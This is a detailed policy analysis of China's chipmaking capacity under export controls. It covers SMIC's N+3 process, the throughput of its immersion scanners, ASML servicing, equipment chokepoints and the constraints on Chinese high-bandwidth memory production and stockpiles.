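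SMIC could also buy a suitable machine. The US export rule of October 2022 covered scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or finer, but it calculated resolution with k1 set at 0.35. That gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner, so the rule did not cover these machines, even though they print 38 nm. ASML had designed the model in question, the NXT:1980Di, with multi-patterning in mind. When the model launched, ASML (2015) reported an overlay of 1.2 nm for wafers that stayed on the same stage of the same machine.

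Lithos Graphien thinks SMIC could accept the risk of tying critical layers to one scanner because ASML's immersion machines are available more than 97% of the time and ASML sent engineers quickly when one failed. This outsider's inference about how SMIC worked fits the chips SMIC has sold, but it does not show how many wafers SMIC had to throw away.

### What is known about SMIC's "5 nm" process

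Two firms have independently taken apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, and both classify the SMIC process used to make it, N+3, as a version of 7 nm, though reports often describe it as 5 nm. The chip came out in late 2025 and was the first made with N+3, SMIC's latest process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls N+3 a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology and finds it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis call it a third-generation 7 nm process. The two firms compete for this kind of work, which makes their agreement more convincing.

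Ahmad and Wagner cut through the chip, measured it with an electron microscope and did the same with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6:

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next layer up | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell (a basic circuit block) | 228 nm | 240 nm |
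| Million transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC's lowest wiring layer is finer than the 36 nm that Intel uses in current chips on its much newer 18A process. That does not make SMIC's process better, because the lowest layer only connects transistors within a cell, and Intel has eased wiring congestion by moving the power lines to the back of the chip. Part of SMIC's density also comes from layout changes, such as placing contacts directly on top of the transistor, which N6 does not do. N+3 is about 5% denser than N6 and about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, judging by the figure Ahmad and Wagner treat as equal to N5.

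The microscope images also indicate how SMIC printed the layers. The pitch of the lowest wiring layer is too fine for one round of self-aligned double patterning, so SMIC must have used quadruple patterning, which fits the alternating line widths. The next two layers, at 38 nm and 40 nm, are at the limit of double patterning. The images cannot show the wavelength of the light, however, so the conclusion that SMIC did this without EUV depends on the export ban as well as on the pattern of the lines.

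The cost of making these chips is less certain. The American Enterprise Institute repeats press estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. Those estimates date from March 2025, months before the first N+3 phone went on sale, so they may be out of date. A TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight wiring, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. A teardown cannot measure yield, because only working chips end up in phones. The Kirin 9030 is also only about 140 square millimetres, and the same density of defects would ruin a larger share of large AI dies.

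Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about the density of N5 with one more generation. It would need quadruple patterning on one more wiring layer, and probably two, along with shorter cells and more closely spaced gates. They consider each change plausible, but the combination harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. This is an estimate of what the geometry allows, and SMIC may not find it worth the price. Immersion scanners therefore seem to allow slow progress at a rising cost, and there is no clear point where it must stop.

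### How many wafers China's scanners could print

If each wafer needs more scanner time, the number of scanners matters. The American Enterprise Institute argues from one year of purchases that China has plenty. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and the institute estimates that about 90 went to China, using a 70% share from CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank. The institute assumes each machine can make up to 2.4 million passes a year and concludes that the 90 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers.

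The purchase figures are fairly well supported. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* also gives 129 machines for 2024 and 131 for 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that ASML sold a majority of its immersion machines to China, which is consistent with the 70% figure but less precise.

The number of passes is easy to reproduce. A scanner running at 275 wafers an hour for the 8,760 hours of a year makes 2.4 million passes, so 90 scanners make 217 million. At 80 immersion passes per wafer, that is enough for 2.7 million wafers. This assumes that every scanner prints advanced logic and runs at its rated speed without a break. No group of real fabs would meet either assumption.

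Scanners in production don't reach their maximum output. If a fab reprints 30% of its wafers, has its machines available 97% of the time and runs them at 80% of rated speed to improve overlay, about 60% of the passes remain, or 1.4 million per scanner. ASML sells the NXT:1980Fi for mid-critical layers in both mature and advanced chips, and China's memory makers need immersion scanners too. CNAS notes that the rules bar specific firms from buying the less advanced models but leave most Chinese firms free to buy them, so it is unlikely that all 90 went to the fabs that make AI chips. The one-third in this table is only an example, because nobody outside China knows the split well.

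| Assumptions | Scanners on advanced logic | Passes per scanner a year | Passes per wafer | Wafers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tools, full speed | 90 | 2.4 million | 80 | 2.7 million |
| Realistic speed | 90 | 1.4 million | 80 | 1.6 million |
| Realistic speed, a third of the tools | 30 | 1.4 million | 80 | 0.5 million |
| The same, with 36 more passes per wafer | 30 | 1.4 million | 116 | 0.4 million |
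| The same, for a third of the whole fleet | 117 | 1.4 million | 116 | 1.4 million |

The last row uses the estimate in @lithos_graphein's article that 350 immersion scanners are operating in China. The lower rows may be too pessimistic, because newer machines can make 330 passes an hour and fabs do not need immersion for all 80 steps.

"Several million" wafers from a single year's purchases is therefore too high an estimate of what China can make, but the think tank's narrower conclusion still holds. It expects that China's existing scanners can print the 1.6 million AI dies Huawei wants in 2026. At about 65 large dies per wafer and a 20% yield, that takes roughly 123,000 wafers, less than a third of the lowest figure in the table.

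Scanner time is therefore unlikely to be limiting China's output of AI chips today. Processing the full 2.7 million wafers, about 225,000 a month, would take four and a half fabs of the size that the analyst Bajarin prices at $16 billion each for 5 nm. Those fabs would cost $72 billion, compared with the $5 billion to $7 billion that the American Enterprise Institute thinks China paid for the scanners. Most of the difference would go on other machines, and multi-patterning requires more of them because each extra pass also takes time on etching, deposition and inspection tools.

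## Other machines, spare parts and servicing

Lithography accounts for nearly 25% of chipmakers' equipment spending, according to SEMI figures in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* The rest goes to machines that coat, etch, implant, clean and inspect wafers. All of these machines need parts, software and repairs for as long as they run. A government that wants to hold back a fab can therefore restrict many things besides lithography scanners, but it needs other governments' help with most of them because the fab can buy from more than one country.

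### How a chokepoint forms and why it lasts

A refusal to sell does the buyer lasting harm only if no other supplier can enter the market soon. Otherwise the buyer waits a year or two and switches to a new supplier, and the old one loses the business for good. ASML's EUV programme shows what keeps new suppliers out.

IAPS estimates that ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to bring EUV to market. That cost is spread over few machines. In spring 2026, ASML told officials in Washington that 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide and another 26 were out of service, as Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. Across those 340 machines, the research cost about €18 million each. A newcomer that spent the same and sold a tenth as many would have to recover €176 million on each one. That is about the full price of a standard machine,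 which *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) puts at around $180 million. A private firm is unlikely to start on those terms, so a rival needs a state that will pay for reasons other than profit.

ASML developed the machine with other companies. Zeiss makes the mirrors, the German firm Trumpf makes the lasers, and Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, spent years on the tin light source. Gilli and colleagues count over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, or roughly 700,000 components when they include the parts inside each subsystem. ASML gives a supplier a specification, tests the result and revises the specification until the parts work together. Getting them to work together is harder than making each part well, because the laser gives off heat and the moving mask causes vibration, while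 other parts have to stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom.

Much of what engineers learn in this work never gets written down, and no single person knows all of it. Gilli and colleagues conclude that a rival who obtained a machine, its blueprints or some of its engineers would gain only a fraction of the knowledge needed to build one, though they accept that any of these could speed up work on particular subsystems. The research firm TrendForce relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that engineers in China damaged an older ASML machine while taking it apart. Such an accident would be consistent with Gilli and colleagues' conclusion.

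The work a fab must do to switch suppliers also protects the established ones. An EUV photoresist must suit the scanner's wavelength and dose without releasing vapours that dirty the optics, so a fab tests it together with the scanner, coating machine, etching process and inspection tools before using it in production. A fab that changes scanners has to repeat much of this work, which may be another reason Nikon struggles to sell its immersion scanners to advanced fabs.

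The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it or use it to gather information. They coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way governments exploit this power. ASML's machines allow both uses. The company says it can detect any interruption or loss of connection across its EUV fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. It said this when the US commerce secretary asked whether an EUV machine had reached China. Some officials remained unconvinced but have published no evidence of one there.

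ASML also illustrates the limits of this idea. The United States does not govern the Dutch company, but claims control over its machines because they contain American technology, such as Cymer's light sources. In November 2026 the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would extend this claim, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

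Buyers also start looking for alternatives as soon as they fear a cutoff. The Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology from 2019, before any significant US control applied to the company, according to press reports cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. A supplier that loses a large customer also has less money for research. China accounted for about 40% of ASML's equipment sales in 2024 and still accounted for 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

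### Who makes the other machines

McGuire told Congress that five firms sell 80% to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. He put their share at 100% for inspection and measurement and for advanced machines in lithography, etching, deposition and mask-making. That is slightly too high, because Lasertec of Japan has a near-monopoly on one type of mask inspection, and ASM International of the Netherlands is a leading maker of machines that deposit films one atomic layer at a time. These two suppliers are of little help to Chinese buyers, since Japan and the Netherlands have aligned many of their controls with those of the United States.

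| Step | What the machine or material does | Main suppliers | Second source if one country refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film below | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes, between the US and Japan |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | Yes, in three countries |
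| Ion implantation | Fires charged atoms into the silicon | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) | Smaller Japanese makers |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks alignment | KLA (US), Lasertec (Japan) for EUV masks | Partly |
| Coating and developing | Applies photoresist and rinses it after exposure | Tokyo Electron (Japan), with essentially 100% for EUV | Not for EUV |
| EUV photoresist | Records the pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Few outside Japan |
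| Design software | Turns a circuit into a layout and tests it | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, with much of its work in the US) | Little outside US reach |

A single country's ban is weakest for etching and deposition machines, because a fab that can no longer buy from Lam Research can try to buy from Tokyo Electron. The machines are still very hard to build. An etcher has to stop at the right layer across billions of features, and the best deposition machines add a single layer of atoms at a time.

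Chinese fabs seem to have turned from American suppliers to Dutch and Japanese ones. McGuire reported a finding by the House Select Committee on the CCP that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. The tripling overstates how far the fabs replaced American suppliers, because no American firm makes scanners that compete with ASML's. Tokyo Electron's part of the increase would be better evidence, but the figure combines the two companies.

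American suppliers are strong in ion implantation, so a US ban does more damage there than in etching. McGuire did not list ion implantation among the steps that the five firms control entirely.

Inspection tools do not change the wafer, so a fab can run without the best ones. But its engineers then find many errors only when they test finished chips, and by that time hundreds of other wafers may have gone through the same faulty step. Because the process takes more than three months, a fab with poor inspection needs much longer to raise its yield. KLA is the largest supplier of these tools.

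Some of the tightest monopolies in the table matter little to China today, because Tokyo Electron's EUV coating machines and Lasertec's EUV mask inspection tools are useful only to a fab with an EUV scanner. If a Chinese firm built such a scanner, it would also need these machines, a suitable photoresist and mask blanks, the flawless plates from which masks are made. Two or three companies make the blanks, including Hoya and AGC of Japan. Gilli and colleagues point out that China would have to develop all of this together, because suppliers design each item to work with the others.

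Unlike the machines, photoresist is used up every day. It also ages in storage, so a buyer cannot stockpile many years' supply. The main Japanese suppliers of EUV resists also sell resists for immersion scanners, and a Japanese refusal to sell these would probably affect Chinese output sooner than a ban on new machines. Lam Research and the South Korean firm Dongjin Semichem are developing alternative EUV resists, but a new resist needs fine resolution, high sensitivity and smooth line edges, and improving one tends to worsen another.

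Software is harder to deny than machines. A design firm that loses its licence may be able to keep running an installed copy, even if the contract forbids it, and software is easier to copy than a machine with 100,000 parts. But a firm without a licence loses support and the updates it needs for the newest manufacturing processes.

### The parts inside the machines

Toolmakers buy many of the modules in their machines, such as vacuum pumps, generators that power the plasma, gas supply units and precision stages. American and Japanese firms are the largest suppliers, according to McGuire, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept competing modules from several vendors. The United States has barred its firms from supplying most Chinese toolmakers, but when McGuire testified in November 2025, Japanese vendors could still sell to them largely without restriction.

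McGuire said that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain sophisticated components that only American firms make. In principle, Washington could stop Dutch and Japanese production of these machines altogether by withholding the components. It could hardly go that far, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel need the same machines, but the threat gives it influence over which customers ASML and Tokyo Electron serve.

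Spare parts are easier to replace than whole machines, at least for older equipment. The industry site SemiWiki quotes an analyst named Allen as saying of Chinese copies of American etching machines that "every single component is the same" and that spare parts for the originals fit the copies. If so, parts for the copies should also fit the originals, and a fab could use them to repair American machines after losing American support. His remark dates from about 2023 and may not apply to a scanner's optics.

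### What suppliers' engineers do after the sale

Until October 2022, American toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan advanced fabs, install and repair equipment, and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that some also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. The October 2022 US rule ended this work at advanced fabs. McGuire said American firms stopped both on-site and remote maintenance there, while firms from allied countries kept staff at fabs run by SMIC and Huawei.

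Liu (2026), in *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*, reports that ASML was hiring about 300 people in China, including engineers for installation, technical support and customer service.

ASML keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' fabs worldwide, and they work twelve-hour shifts day and night. According to Gilli and colleagues, a new engineer trains for close to a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working alone on a machine. They describe an engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and recognised that it was about to burst, which would have stopped the whole machine at once.

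Much of the routine work is replacing parts that wear out. A DUV scanner makes its light with electric discharges in a gas, and these slowly erode the electrodes. In an etching machine, the plasma that cuts the wafer also attacks the parts around it. Engineers also recalibrate stages, sensors and lenses, because small shifts in any of them worsen overlay. SMIC has less room for overlay error than TSMC because of its multi-patterning.

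DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, which cites CNAS and argues for ending ASML's service there. ASML's service revenue in China is most commonly estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has put the loss from a servicing ban much higher, at 14% to 15% of revenue. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. Service in China accounts for only about 3% to 4% of revenue, so his figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines.

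### How many ASML machines are in China

Published counts of ASML machines in China range from about 300 to 1,400, mostly because they cover different things. The largest is from DIGITIMES's *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, in which Liang and Hsiao reported nearly 1,400 at the end of 2023 and added that most might not be suitable for advanced chips. That figure includes measuring and inspection equipment as well as scanners. An editor commenting on Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* presumed that fewer than 600 were lithography machines, but ASML does not publish the split.

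The lower counts cover immersion scanners, the machines that matter for 7 nm chips. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban their export, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 from 2012 to early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports the group's breakdown of 270 scanners of the NXT:1980i type and 28 newer models. The other 45 or so are older, according to the Russian article *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). The total excludes imports by fabs in China owned by multinational companies.

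About 179 of China's 343 immersion scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, so it had roughly 164 at the end of 2023. Those 164 were only about one in eight of the 1,400 ASML machines that DIGITIMES counted at the time. The estimate of 164 matches the Hindustan Times report that China's fleet of at least 340 had more than doubled since the end of 2023.

These counts agree, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them may come from the same estimate. Tom's Hardware notes that no one can reconstruct the yearly numbers from ASML's accounts. The accounts do show that the numbers are possible, since ASML sold well over 90 immersion scanners worldwide in each year.

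It is also unclear how many of the machines are running. @lithos_graphein's estimate of 350 covers machines in operation, while the Centre for Technology & Statecraft counted imports. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the equipment and spare parts they had bought, and CSIS infers that many machines had not yet been installed. China probably owns about 340 immersion scanners outside foreign-owned fabs and runs somewhat fewer.

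### How quickly output would fall without servicing

An IO+ article from November 2026 estimates that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source or calculation for this estimate. If machines need specialised maintenance every six months, yields would begin to fall after two or three missed visits, which is plausible for the most delicate layers. The estimate does not cover when fabs would stop.

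McGuire testified that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. Elsewhere in the same testimony, he said only that a ban on allied servicing would probably degrade China's advanced production. He gave no timeframe for either claim, and the milder one is easier to defend.

The best available test began in October 2022, when American firms stopped servicing their etching, deposition and inspection machines at SMIC's advanced fabs. Three years later, SMIC was selling chips made with its new N+3 process. ASML's support has also been incomplete. In April 2024 its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that for a limited number of machines in China, the company could provide service but could not use American parts (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). SMIC's progress is strong evidence against a collapse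 within 18 months for etching and deposition, but weaker evidence for scanners, because ASML engineers were still servicing them.

Chinese fabs have also prepared for losing access to ASML. They have been upgrading wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on older scanners with help from independent engineers and secondary suppliers, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. People who can upgrade a stage can probably also repair one. The fabs have spare parts in stock, and they could take more from machines they do not need.

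Suppose a servicing ban cuts the availability of a fab's 30 advanced-logic scanners from 97% to 70%, and the fab dismantles one in five for parts. It would keep about 58% of its scanner time, and at 36 extra passes per wafer its output would fall from roughly 360,000 wafers a year to about 210,000. That is still more than the 123,000 wafers needed, at a 20% yield, for the 1.6 million AI dies Huawei wants in 2026. But if poorer overlay also halved the yield to 10%, Huawei would need 246,000 wafers and the fab would fall short. These rates are guesses, but they suggest that a servicing ban would hurt China's AI chip production more by making patterning less accurate than by putting scanners out of action.

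Whoever maintained the scanners after ASML left would also learn from them. @lithos_graphein expects the work to go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could dismantle the machines and collect operating data that even the fabs cannot see today. The Hindustan Times article adds that the company could also hire ASML's local staff. @lithos_graphein argues that this would help China build its own scanners, while Gilli and colleagues think that access to machines and engineers transfers only part of the necessary knowledge. Their case is mainly about EUV, however, and maintaining an existing immersion scanner is much easier than designing a new one.

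## High-bandwidth memory and packaging

SMIC's scanners can probably print all the logic dies Huawei wants in 2026 for Ascend, its line of AI accelerators. But an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese firms make very little of it. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that memory had replaced logic as the main limit on Huawei's output. They noted that Chinese trade negotiators had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines. This is modest evidence, since negotiators may leave out requests they expect to be refused.

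### Why an accelerator waits for memory

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory. It also reads a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, as OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* explains. The memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it delivers per second, therefore puts a ceiling on how fast one user can get an answer:

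tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token for a single user. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.35 TB a second from memory, so that user gets at most 3,350 / 70, or about 48 tokens a second. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token. At roughly two operations per weight, a token needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which a chip that does 10^15 a second finishes in 0.14 milliseconds, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

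Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, because one pass over the weights can produce the next token for all of them. But each user needs a separate cache, so memory capacity limits the number of users. A 70 GB model leaves 10 GB free on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. If each cache takes 1 GB, the chip can serve ten users. Memory bandwidth limits each of them to about 42 tokens a second, and the chip still calculates only about 6% of the time.

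| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user at 70 GB per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 46 tokens/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | up to 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 tokens/s |

Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Huawei is therefore much closer to Nvidia on work limited by memory bandwidth than on work limited by calculation speed.

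Calculation speed limits how fast a chip can process a user's prompt, because the chip has all the prompt's tokens at once and can use each weight many times per read from memory. Huawei built the 950PR for this stage and gave the 950DT faster memory for writing answers. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, HiBL 1.0, according to Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology*. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. It suspects the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, already produces in volume.

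Developers can also reduce the bytes a model reads. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the data and doubles the ceiling, but loses some accuracy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for any one token. At one byte per weight, it reads about 49 GB per token but needs 1,600 GB of memory, or twelve 950DTs, to hold all its weights. OhmyNews argues that such savings let Chinese-made memory handle a wider range of work. Epoch AI notes that they also help Nvidia's customers.

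### How a stack is made

A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Each stack can therefore transfer up to about 1,230 GB a second (1,024 × 9.6 / 8). An ordinary DRAM chip has 8 or 16 data connections.

The manufacturer starts with wafers of DRAM dies. These dies are larger than ordinary ones but do not need the newest lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (2024). An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. One HBM chip can have about 3,000 of these vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The manufacturer then glues the wafer to a carrier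 and grinds down its back until about 50 micrometres of silicon remain, roughly the thickness of a fine human hair.

A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. A bonding machine stacks eight or more of them on a base die and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. The base die passes data between the stack and the processor. Finally, a packaging firm places several stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring.

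Many of the machines for this work are still open to Chinese buyers. The table combines Epoch AI's list of stacking tools with what Patel and colleagues wrote about solder bonding:

| Step | Toolmakers | Under export control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research's machines, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
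| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Temporary gluing, cutting | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group, DISCO | No |
| Bonding with solder bumps | Hanmi | Advanced machines for HBM3 |
| Bonding copper directly to copper | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Patel and colleagues do not think the ban on Hanmi's machines matters much, because a manufacturer can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. They consider the TSV machines critical, but wrote in 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading ones from Japan. Epoch AI agrees about the etching machines but lists Tokyo Electron's deposition machines as controlled. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected the United States to blacklist it.

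### Where the yield goes

CXMT seems to have the machines to make HBM, but most of what it makes is defective. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people familiar with the matter who put the yield of its HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports 25% to 30% for CXMT's older eight-layer HBM3, before final checks that reject more. It attributes the losses mainly to the TSVs and to aligning and joining the layers. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and CXMT has published no yields.

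Small differences per layer produce this gap. If a failure in any of eight layers ruins the stack and every layer is equally likely to succeed, a 25% yield means each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means almost 96%. At 25%, CXMT uses 32 dies for every good stack, while a maker with a 70% yield uses about 11. CXMT therefore needs nearly three times as many DRAM wafers for the same output.

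Failures in the final package are the most expensive, because they also waste good logic dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes an 80% yield for Huawei's packages and regards packaging as one of China's stronger fields, since JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. CXMT can also send its wafers to such firms for stacking, whereas SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do that work themselves. Patel and colleagues conclude that controls aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the supply chain. JCET showed an HBM3E design with 960 GB/s of bandwidth per stack at a trade fair in spring 2026, but Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* reported that Chinese firms could make only short trial runs.

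Huawei is developing high-bandwidth memory without solder bumps. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) describes a Huawei paper on the draft programme of a chip conference in February 2027. The memory has 4,096 data connections, twice the HBM4 standard, and five layers, which Huawei bonds copper to copper as whole wafers. According to Epoch AI's list, no export control covers the machines that do this bonding. The flash memory maker YMTC already uses the method in its products.

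A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers, however, cannot pick out the good dies first, so a bad die on one wafer ends up in a stack with good dies from the others. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will work, unless spare circuits can replace the faulty parts. The paper's title is the only public information on Huawei's design, so the design's yield and manufacturer are unknown.

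### The stockpile

Huawei has kept producing accelerators mostly because Chinese firms bought foreign HBM before the rules changed. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million left Samsung between 2 December 2024, when the US announced its HBM controls, and 31 December, when firms had to comply in full. Samsung had won little business from Western accelerator makers and had stock to sell, and the press had reported for months that controls were coming.

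An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million accelerators if none are lost. With Epoch AI's figure of 80% for packaging yield, the number falls to 1.3 million.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the memory lasted somewhat longer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025. That leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the start of 2026. The estimate starts from the same 13 million stacks, so it does not confirm that figure. Most of the stacks were HBM2E, an older type, with 16 GB each. They do not fit the 950DT, which has four memory sites that take 24 GB stacks.

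Smuggling has added to China's supply of HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied HBM to China inside packages with non-functional chips. They think this route closed after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the quantities from unusual jumps in the two firms' monthly revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

Some foreign HBM still reaches China, but grey-market buyers there pay several times what it costs elsewhere, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The article reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At the reported price, it offers about half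 the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

### What Chinese memory makers can do in late 2026

CXMT is doing very well in ordinary memory. Its revenue rose more than sevenfold to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Playtech's *China își dezvoltă rapid industria semiconductorilor* reports a net profit of 132 billion yuan for the first nine months, after a loss of 5.28 billion in the same period of 2025. CXMT has three fabs that each process about 100,000 wafers a month. It plans to raise the total above 600,000, and Morgan Stanley expects the total to reach 500,000 by 2028.

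CXMT has achieved this without EUV scanners. Its fifth-generation process is in mass production. For the sixth, it has tested prototypes with a 4F² cell design, which stands the transistor upright so that each memory cell takes about a third less area than in the usual layout. The design fits more memory on a chip without finer lines, so it suits a company that must rely on immersion scanners.

YMTC, the other large Chinese memory maker, mostly makes flash memory, which stores data but is too slow to feed an accelerator. It may become a second source of DRAM. It is preparing a third fab in Wuhan with capacity for about 50,000 wafers a month by 2027, and Playtech reports that around half of the fab's output could be DRAM.

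HBM has gone much less smoothly. A press report in August 2024 said that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2, two years early, but the company missed its target of launching HBM3 in the first half of 2026. Reports in September 2026 said that it had begun risk production of HBM3E, meaning small runs before the process is ready for volume. It sent samples to Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and to the AI chip designer Cambricon. In October, The Standard reported that limited production would start within two months and that the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* cites people who put CXMT three to five years behind the leaders.

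The origin of Huawei's memory is harder to establish. Huawei says the 950DT uses its own HBM, HiZQ 2.0, but has not said who makes it. Epoch AI's model attributes most of the production to CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC. Yet *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. If that is right, Huawei is either shipping few 950DTs or putting foreign memory in some of them. According to a second-hand report on unwire.hk, Huawei has told customers that Samsung and SK Hynix will supply a considerable share of the HBM for its next flagship, the 960DT. That would fit continued dependence on foreign memory.

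### Whether the shortage ends in 2027

In the hopeful case, T-Head and Cambricon finish their tests and use CXMT's HBM3E in products they sell in 2027, just as CXMT's new capacity comes into use. Tom's Hardware adds that many Chinese accelerators do not need anything newer than HBM3E. CXMT also has the money, having raised 57.9 billion to 66.6 billion yuan, depending on the report, in its July share sale. But Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research calls CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale", and Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies says the remaining gap in memory technology is "hard to close".

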